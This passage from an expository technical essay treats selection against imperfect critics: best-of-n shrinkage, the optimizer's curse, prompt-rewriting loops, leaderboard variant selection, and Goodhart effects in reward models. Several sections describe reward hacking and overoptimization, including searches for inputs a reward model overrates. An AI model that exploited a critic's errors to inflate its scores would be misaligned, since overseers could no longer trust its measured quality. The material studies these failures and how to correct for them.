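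A reader who can check every step and knows the premises are true can ignore both the critic and the count. A comment under *The Bottom Line* names machine-verifiable proof as a format a clever arguer cannot sabotage, though it takes a great deal of work.

Most readers miss some errors. A reader's check is most valuable when the author could not test arguments on the reader beforehand. Suppose a reader accepts every sound argument and one in ten of the unsound arguments that the critic passed. If the generator searched through 50 arguments against the critic alone, the reader's check raises the ratio from 1.08 to about 10. The long search doesn't weaken this check, because the generator wasn't looking for arguments that would get past this reader. If the author instead tried all 50 on this reader, or on colleagues who miss the same errors, the ratio would be about 4.5, and with 500 attempts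 it would be 1.09.

Checking the steps of an argument does not reveal what its author left out. Someone arguing that a box holds a diamond can truthfully say that it has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds have more blue stamps, while omitting that every other sign points to the other box. The agents' regressions also passed this kind of check. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a correct test should. A referee could have checked every line of code without finding a mistake, because the error came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. Human analysts can make such choices too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a case in which 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed about the sign of the effect, and it proposes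 running all the defensible analyses instead of one.

The objection also fails when the reader can check an argument's logic but not its premises. Anyone can write a valid argument for any thesis. For example, "If snow is white, people have free will. Snow is white. Therefore, people have free will." Only the first premise is in doubt. Philosophers choose more plausible premises, but an author can search through premises as easily as through arguments and keep the ones that readers can't refute. If an argument has five independent premises, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 59%. Even 90% may be too high if the author chose the premises because they sounded convincing.

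## Choosing the candidate with the highest score

Many critics return a score instead of a verdict. A judge model may grade a proof from 0 to 100, and a test suite can report the share of tests that a program passes. The usual way to use such a critic is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. Unlike a fixed passing threshold, the score needed to win rises as n grows, because the winner has to beat all the other candidates. A candidate can win because it is good or because the critic happens to overrate it.

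### Splitting the score into quality and error

In the simplest model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality has mean M and variance V across candidates, and the error has mean zero and variance E. Both follow normal distributions, and the error is independent of quality. The scores then follow a normal distribution with mean M and variance V + E. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies on average k standard deviations above the mean, where k is 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The expected top score is therefore

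M + k√(V + E)

To find what the winner is worth, imagine its distance from the mean as the sum of many small independent pieces of equal variance, some belonging to quality and the rest to error. Someone who knows only the total has no reason to expect more from one piece than from another. Quality's expected part of the total is therefore its share of the variance, V / (V + E). If b stands for this share, the expected quality of a candidate with score x is

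M + b(x − M)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the score towards the mean. The table uses M = 0 and V = E = 1, so b is one half.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Highest quality among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

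The winner's score overstates its quality by 1.25 on average with 16 candidates and by 2.29 with 1,000. This is regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Expected quality still rises from 1.25 to 2.29, so under these assumptions it is right to keep the top candidate even though its score is too high. A noisier critic slows the improvement without reversing it. If E is 9 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 has an expected score of 10.2 and an expected quality of 1.02. Quality can stop rising if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

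A user who knows M, V and E does not need n to value the winner, because the other candidates' scores carry no information about its quality. A candidate that scores 2.50 is worth 1.25 on average whether it was the only one or the best of 16. But a user who receives only the winner may not know M, the generator's average, and then n matters a great deal. If V and E are 1, a top score of 2.50 from 16 candidates suggests that M is about 0. The same score from 1,000 candidates suggests an M of about −2.1, which makes the winner worth only 0.2.

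### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts meet the same problem when they estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) summarizes their finding that the selected option's estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased before the selection, so the person choosing should expect to be disappointed.

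Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the options' true values, shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean, more so if the estimate is noisy, and chooses the option with the highest adjusted estimate. If the prior is right, that option will on average be as good as its adjusted estimate.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment lowers expectations without changing the ranking. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change which candidate is chosen. With M = 0 and V = 1, a candidate that scores 3.0 under an error variance of 4 has an adjusted score of 3.0 × 1/5, or 0.6. A candidate that scores 2.0 under an error variance of 0.5 has an adjusted score of 2.0 × 1/1.5, or 1.33, so it is the better choice.

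Berman and colleagues distinguish two gaps that people often confuse. With 16 candidates in the table above, the winner's score exceeds its own quality by 1.25 and the best candidate's quality by 0.73. The difference, 0.52, is the regret, which is the quality the user loses by not choosing the best candidate. Lowering the reported score does not change the regret. In their simulated experiments, choosing by the plain averages of all the data kept regret lowest, although those averages were often poor forecasts of the winner's performance.

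### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

Systems that improve themselves make this kind of selection repeatedly. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model sees the current instruction, a description of the task and four mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a small selection set that stays the same in every round, and adopts the best version if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items, which were not used for selection.

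For their main study, they wrote down the hypotheses in advance and ran eight loops for each combination of model, task and selection-set size. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). The table gives averages in percentage points.

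| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | The same, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The selection score overstated final accuracy by an average of 13 to 20 points in loops with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points in loops with 256. With 16 items, the score was a poor guide to whether the loop had worked. On Banking77, it rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set produced better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

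These loops differ from best-of-n because the current instruction is usually better than the rewrites competing with it. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, so selection can lower quality even when errors are normally distributed. Suppose every rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measured gain has an error with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is typical for 16 items. Each rewrite then has a 27% chance of looking like an improvement, and whenever the loop adopts one, it records a gain while accuracy falls by 5 points.

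### What reusing the items does

Because the loop reuses its items, an instruction that happens to suit them keeps its inflated score. Theory bounds this inflation by how much information the scores reveal, but Hu and Tang measured it directly. With 16 items, and after subtracting the starting instruction's own chance error, the current instruction's score was 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high in the last ten.

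The inflation grew more slowly than a model of repeated selection on new items would predict. For changes the loop adopted in the first round, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that a normal model predicted. For changes adopted against an already selected instruction, they were too high by 5.2 points, whereas the same model, which assumes new items each time, predicted 9.7.

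Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. If the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 70% by luck, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will usually lose to it, unless the rewrite benefits from the same lucky items. The inflated score therefore blocks bad rewrites and some good ones. Their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

Drawing new items in every round removes the bar. In the one setting where the researchers tried this, with 64 items on TREC, the loops adopted twice as many changes but had a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison used only three runs of each kind.

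### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If lucky rewrites get through, a natural response is to demand stronger evidence before adopting one. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule, which adopts any measured improvement, with three stricter rules:

- a significance test (McNemar's test) of the best rewrite against the current instruction;
- select-then-confirm, which picks the best rewrite on half of the items and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half;
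- a Bayesian gate, which shrinks each measured gain towards the average effect of rewrites in an earlier pilot study and adopts the best rewrite only if its adjusted gain is positive.

Under the shrinkage formula, the Bayesian rule can require a large measured gain. Suppose rewrites lose 5 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 points. Then b is 25/89, and the adjusted gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds 12.8 points.

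None of the three alternatives to the simple rule improved the complete runs. With 16 items, loops ended 2.1 points lower with the Bayesian gate than with the simple rule and 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm, though chance could explain both differences. The significance test did far worse on TREC, ending 7 points below the simple rule with the smaller model and 12 points below with the larger. Sixteen items are rarely enough for a significant result, so across eight runs the test accepted only two changes for the smaller model and one for the larger.

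The Bayesian gate did help with single decisions on new items. With 16 items, the simple rule lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the gate did 0.77 points better than the rule, mainly by accepting fewer changes. This benefit vanished in complete runs, possibly because luck had inflated the current instruction's score, which already made the simple rule stricter than it looks.

### More candidates or better scores

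A user with a fixed budget can score many candidates roughly or a few precisely. Under the normal model, a compromise works best. Suppose the budget covers 256 item scores, V is 1, and a score based on one item has an error variance of 16. Scoring four candidates on 64 items each yields a winner worth 0.92, compared with 1.25 for 16 candidates on 16 items each and 1.05 for 64 candidates on four items each.

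Hu and Tang found something similar with GEPA, a program that evolves instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. On TREC, the same budget allowed 91 candidates with a validation set of 16 items, but only 9 with a set of 256. The returned instructions were about equally good, with held-out gains of 18.5 and 19.0 points. But the gain measured on the validation set itself was 45 points for the small set and 17 for the large one. Scores from the small set were good enough to guide the search, but not to report the result.

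More items should help more clearly when the set of candidates stays nearly the same. MIPROv2, another optimizer, chose from almost the same instructions with 16 items as with 256, and its held-out gain on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256.

### Private variants on a leaderboard

Selection can also happen before the public sees any score. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and then chose which one to publish. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model selected from those 27 took second place on the leaderboard.

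To measure the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, since with intervals of about ±21 points, identical copies would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But ordinary noise causes the winner's curse, and with errors of that size, publishing only the higher-scoring of two identical copies would inflate the score by about 6 points on average.

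The larger dispute was over the effect of testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points with ten variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 in another. The operators replied that the result depended entirely on the spread of the simulated scores, which they called arbitrary. In their own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes inflated the top score by about 11 points. The normal model gives the same figure for 50 identical candidates if each score has a standard error of about 5 points, roughly half the standard error of the two copies' scores.

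*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Private testing can therefore raise a published score a lot while adding only a small bias. For example, if the true quality of 27 variants has a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 11, the top variant will score about 46 points above the average variant, with about 35 of those points due to real quality and 11 due to luck.

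Even a real boost can distort the ranking of companies. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a company whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival by submitting several variants when the rival submits one. The operators answer that any company may test several variants, as far as capacity allows.

Votes cast after the choice are free of the selection bias because they did not affect which variant won. Pooling 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones would leave about half of the inflation, and using only the new ones would leave none. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release.

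### How to correct a winning score

The correction needs M, V and E. M is the average score of all the candidates, so the user has to keep the scores of the candidates that weren't chosen. V is the scores' variance minus E, or zero if that difference is negative. Most of the effort therefore goes into estimating E.

If the score is an average over test items, the results for each item are enough to estimate E. For example, if candidates are scored on the same 64 items and any two of them get different results on about 16% of the items, the difference between two candidates has a variance of about 0.16 per item. Each candidate contributes half of this, and dividing by 64 gives E = 0.00125, a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance is 0.0025. Subtracting E leaves V = 0.00125, so b is one half. A winner that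 scores 8 points above the average candidate is then probably about 4 points better than average.

This method covers only the luck of which items were in the test. Similarly, grading the same proof several times with a judge model reveals random variation but not mistakes the judge makes every time, such as giving extra marks for length. Suppose a judge's scores for a batch of proofs have mean 60 and variance 100, and the highest-scoring proof has 80. If repeated grading gives an error variance of 20, b is 0.8 and the winner's estimated true score is 76. If a comparison with expert grades shows that the error variance is really 64, b is 0.36 and the estimate is 67.

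The user can also take a shortcut by asking experts to grade a random sample of candidates and fitting a straight line that predicts their grade from the critic's score. The slope of the line is b. Random errors in the grades make the slope less precise but do not bias it.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied the correction to a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tested up to three new prompts on real users and adopted the one that most increased the share who came back the next day, if any did. Across all 19 prompts tested, the true effects averaged about 1.0% with a standard deviation of 1.9%, while the measurements had an average standard error of 3.05%. The correction shrank the first winner's gain from 5.9%, measured with a standard error of 5.0%, to 1.6%. The round-five winner had a smaller measured gain, 5.1%, but its standard error was only 2.4%,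 so its corrected gain was larger, at 2.6%. The measured gains compound to 29.4% and the corrected gains to 13.2%, with a 95% interval for the corrected total from 4.4% to 22.7%. As a check, they also simulated the selection and subtracted the resulting bias, which gave a total of 11.1%.

Shrinkage works less well when all candidates share an error. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, it cut the average overstatement of the final gain from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the corrected estimates for particular tasks and models were still off by as much as 8.5 points. The loops had adapted to their items, which moved the scores of all the rewrites together, and a correction based on differences between rewrites cannot account for a shared shift.

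Hu and Tang removed the bias by scoring only the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This also cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7 and used about a tenth of the loop's scoring budget. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain in those loops, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred new items.

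If no new evidence is available, the user can choose the winner on one part of the data, estimate its value on the other, then swap the parts and average the two estimates. Berman and colleagues found that this procedure, called cross-fitting, had the least bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was best when they differed greatly.

The winner's quality may also fall short of its score because of causal Goodhart, in which someone raises the score in a way that doesn't change quality. Scores and quality grades alone may not be enough to tell whether this happened.

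## When the highest scores belong to errors

If a critic's errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on quality, the top-scoring candidate is still the best choice, even though its score overstates its quality. This stops being true when the highest scores go mostly to flawed outputs. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Searching longer then selects worse outputs, even though the critic hasn't changed and its ordinary scores are as reliable as before.

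### Precision at the top of the score range

Suppose a judge model grades proofs from 0 to 100, and 30% of the generator's proofs are correct. Out of 1,000 proofs, the scores look like this.

| Score | Correct proofs | Wrong proofs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 90–99 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Below 90 | 120 | 679 | 15% |

With a passing score of 90, this is a good critic, passing 60% of correct proofs and 3% of wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of 20. But one proof in 1,000 gets the highest score despite containing an error, so a best-of-n search selects such a proof whenever one is among the n candidates. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999^n.

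| Candidates | Chance that the fooling error wins | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 1% | 81% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 88% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.6% |

Choosing the highest-scoring proof works very well with up to about 25 candidates, but with 5,000 it is far worse than picking a proof at random. A user who instead picked at random from the proofs scoring 90 or more would be right 90% of the time, however many candidates there were.

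Iyengar proves the general result. If the winner has score x, its chance of being correct is the share of outputs with that score that are correct:

p × c(x) / (p × c(x) + (1 − p) × w(x))

Here c(x) and w(x) are the densities of correct and wrong outputs at score x. This is the usual formula for the precision of a pass, with the ratio of densities in place of t / f. As n grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so accuracy approaches the precision at the top. For a pass-or-fail critic, the limit was the average precision of everything that passes. Which limit is higher depends on the critic.

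Iyengar found that Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, selected answers well on one benchmark and poorly on another. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by judge verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than relying on a single judge call (46% to 49%). On software issues from SWE-bench Verified, taking the top score beat every fixed threshold once there were at least two attempts. So the top score is often the best guide available, but a user has to check this for each kind of task.

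### When wrong answers have more scattered scores

Errors can also fill the top of the score range gradually, even if no single error fools the critic. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, the outcome depends mostly on the average scores when n is small and on the spreads when n is large.

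Suppose half of the answers are correct. Their scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25. The precision at each score is then:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer is correct | 63% | 73% | 75% | 70% | 56% | 32% | 11% |

As an answer's score rises, the answer becomes more likely to be correct up to a score of about 2.8, and less likely after that. Best-of-n accuracy peaks at about 75% with around 30 candidates, falls to roughly 64% with 3,000, and drops to about a third with a million. This decline is much slower than with the fooling error. Accuracy falls only because the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of correct ones. If the spreads were equal, the answer with the higher score would always be more likely to be correct.

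Yano and colleagues show that going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. What happens with very many candidates depends only on the upper tails. The two are separate, so accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall. They call the last pattern reward hacking. For normal scores it occurs when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, and the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

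n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

In the example this is e^8, or about 3,000. By that point the correct answers have lost their lead, and accuracy starts to fall well before then.

They also propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. The user fits two overlapping normal distributions to the candidates' scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and stops before the crossover. Synthetic data and real reward model scores were consistent with the theory. But an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would barely affect the fit, so the rule cannot protect against it. The assumption that the higher-scoring group is correct is also part of what needs checking.

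Even when correct answers eventually get the top score, the failure rate falls slowly as the number of candidates, n, grows. With a perfect selector it falls exponentially with n, but with an imperfect one and normally distributed scores it falls at best like a power of n. If the scores of correct answers have 1.25 times the standard deviation of those of wrong answers, halving the failure rate takes about four times as many candidates.

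### Why a small search cannot reveal the limit

It would be convenient to test a critic with ten candidates per problem and extrapolate to 1,000. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, explain why this fails, using the critic's ROC curve. This curve plots t against f as the passing threshold moves from the strictest setting to the most lenient. The strictest thresholds are near the origin, so the slope there is the ratio of correct to wrong outputs that pass when only the very highest scores do, each counted as a share of its own kind. The limit of best-of-n accuracy depends on this slope and the base rate:

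p × slope / (p × slope + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3, a slope of 21 gives a limit of 90%, and a slope of zero gives a limit of zero.

A search with ten candidates reveals little about the top 0.1% of scores, because its winner is rarely in that range. If the judge from the first table gave the fooling error a low score but was otherwise unchanged, the winner would be correct 82% of the time instead of 81% with ten candidates, and 90% instead of 33% with 1,000. Telling the two versions of the judge apart by their success rates with ten candidates would take on the order of 10,000 labelled searches.

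Dorner and colleagues prove that it is generally impossible to predict performance with a large budget from performance with a small one. They also find that rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one scores above a threshold, does better than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, but that both methods tend to the same limit. This is consistent with the first example, where a threshold of 90 gave a steady 90% because the threshold stayed fixed. A user who kept raising the threshold as the budget grew would end up accepting only proofs that score 100, which are all wrong.

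Iyengar ran into the same difficulty when forecasting the results of top-score selection on software issues. The forecast was 5 points too high using the measured upper tail of the scores, and 7 points too low when a normal distribution's tail replaced it. A simple power-law curve had an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for Iyengar's own method, but the test went no further than 16 attempts.

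A critic that only accepts or rejects answers can't score an accepted error above an accepted correct answer. For such critics, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a plateau like the one in the success formula for repeated attempts.

### Light and heavy tails

How badly a long search can go wrong depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Normally distributed errors have light tails, and an error ten standard deviations above the mean essentially never happens. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and one error in 1,000 exceeds 10 while one in a million exceeds 100.

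*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true quality plus error. It proves that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a generator can raise its average score by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from its original distribution arbitrarily small. It does this by producing outputs with enormous errors slightly more often.

With the 1/x³ tail, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If they occur once in 1,000 instead, the average score rises by at least one point, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.013 nats. If errors above a million occur once in a million outputs, the score also rises by at least one point, and the divergence is about 0.00003 nats. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by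 one point requires a divergence of at least half a nat. Staying close to the original distribution therefore limits how far errors can inflate the score when tails are light, but not when they are heavy.

Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only outputs that score above a high threshold, which resembles best-of-n. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the selected outputs returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

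El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how the quality of the selected outputs changes on the way to these limits. With exponential errors and bounded quality, it rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average. During the fall, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top candidates.

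With the 1/x³ tail, an error known to exceed x averages 1.5x, so among outputs that pass a cutoff, worse ones can score higher on average. If the cutoff is a score of 10, an output of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass score 15 on average. An output of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass average 1 + 13.5, or 14.5.

They use the power-law case to derive a strict rule of thumb for critics whose errors might have power-law tails. If scores and quality have a 0.9 correlation, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or the best of about seven. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

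They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape what users want. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with actual user satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on their measure, at 61,099, had an actual satisfaction score of only 986, while the best available setting would have reached 56,539. The model is a toy, but most people choosing a metric would find a correlation of 0.8 reassuring.

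Most of these theorems assume that errors are independent of quality, which is probably false for real critics. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two cases. It calls the effect benign if quality still reaches its maximum although the score becomes uninformative among the top candidates, weak if quality stays below its maximum, and strong if quality falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any negative correlation between score and quality among the top candidates, but the table uses the newer terms.

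| Error in the score | True quality | Effect of ever tighter selection on quality | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Normal | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Exponential, independent | Bounded | Rises to a plateau | Weak |
| Power law, independent | Bounded | Rises, then returns to the average | Weak |
| Power law, independent | Power law with a heavier tail | Keeps rising | None |
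| Heavy-tailed, larger for worse outputs | Exponential | Falls to the minimum | Strong |

For normal distributions, dependence between quality and error changes how much of a high score reflects quality. If V is the variance of quality, E the variance of the error and C their covariance, each extra point of score adds (V + C) / (V + E + 2C) points of expected quality. With V = E = 1 and C = 0, this gives the one half used earlier to correct a winning score. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the effect stays benign as long as V is larger than E. Otherwise, it may be harmful. With V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, the critic overrates bad outputs and underrates good ones, and each extra point of score lowers expected quality by a quarter of a point, even though the tails are light.

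In their heavy-tailed case, worse outputs tend to have larger errors, so selecting for a high score selects for bad outputs. Here quality fell faster when the tail of the error was lighter, the reverse of the usual pattern. The user therefore needs to know both how heavy the tail is and which outputs the critic overrates.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were close to normally distributed. The evidence for heavy tails in Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous.

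They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^−1340. A generator that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original and would raise its average score by less than 0.03.

This is good news about the most extreme failures, but it has limits. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. The sample of 16,000 texts is also small. Even if none of them contained an error that fooled the critic, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of such errors would be about one in 5,300. At that rate, a search through 10,000 candidates would probably find one. The two models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer critics need their own measurements.

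Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed score rules out catastrophic Goodhart in their sense. The highest-scoring outputs can still be errors. The judge in the first example had a maximum score of 100, and its best-of-n accuracy fell almost to zero.

### How to read an overoptimization curve

Experimenters can also directly measure how quality changes as selection pressure increases. In the classic 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, and had it label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 of these pairs. They then tracked the gold score as they optimized language models against the smaller reward models.

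To compare different amounts of pressure, they used KL divergence. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They wrote d for the square root of this number and found that the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

gain = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues measured the gain in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients α and β must be fitted for each reward model and each method. Roughly, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization lowers it. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and found that it shrank smoothly as the reward models got larger.

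If a best-of-n experiment gives α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 3 and falls to zero at d = α/β = 6.

| Candidates | KL (nats) | d | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.87 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.87 |
| about 10^16 | 36 | 6.00 | 0 |

The peak is very flat. Going from 1,000 candidates to 22,000 adds only 0.03, and a million candidates do as well as 1,000. Nobody will draw 10^16 candidates, so on this curve, overdoing best-of-n in practice just wastes computation. KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n applies only mild pressure.

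Reinforcement learning can go much further, and it can also teach a generator the critic's weak points. Its formula peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 4.1, or about 16 nats, and falls to zero at d = 11, or about 120 nats. The formula is unreliable for very small amounts of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Distances from the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement.

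Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries beat reference summaries. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which they had used for best-of-n. Data like these can show that a peak exists without settling the shape of the curve beyond it.

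To fit the best-of-n curve, the user can divide each measured gain by its d. The formula predicts that these ratios lie on a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. But small measurement errors can shift the estimated peak a lot. Suppose the user measures only at 10 and 1,000 candidates, where the true gains in the example are 0.57 and 0.87. If the first measurement is 0.05 too high and the second 0.05 too low, the estimated peak moves from 22,000 candidates to about 660. If the errors go the other way, it moves to several hundred billion.

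Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Dorner and colleagues, which shows only that such extrapolation isn't guaranteed to work. It worked here because the relation between the small and gold reward models changed smoothly in that range. Extrapolation fails for the judge with the fooling error, where the change isn't smooth. A curve fitted to that judge's accuracy with 1, 10 and 25 candidates predicts 91% with 100 candidates and 88% with 1,000, but the true figures are 81% and 33%.

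### How far the critic's training data reaches

A critic trained on more examples should withstand more pressure, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly like

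√min(ln M, K)

Their theory assumes that the true quality of responses is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and combines two upper limits on the gain. The first is σ√(2K), which holds even for a perfect critic. In the notation above, the gain cannot exceed 1.41d, so α = 0.6 is a little over 40% of what is possible. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and only some share r of them is relevant to a given prompt. In this model, comparisons provide no information about the other responses, so the generator can at best pick the top one of about 2rM responses, for a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2rM)).

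K should therefore grow in step with ln(rM). A smaller divergence gives up some of the possible gain, while a larger one risks optimizing for the critic's mistakes. With 300,000 comparisons and r at one in 1,000, the data support a divergence of about 6.4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n with about 1,600 candidates, and a gain of at most 3.6σ. Ten times as much data would raise that limit to only 4.2σ.

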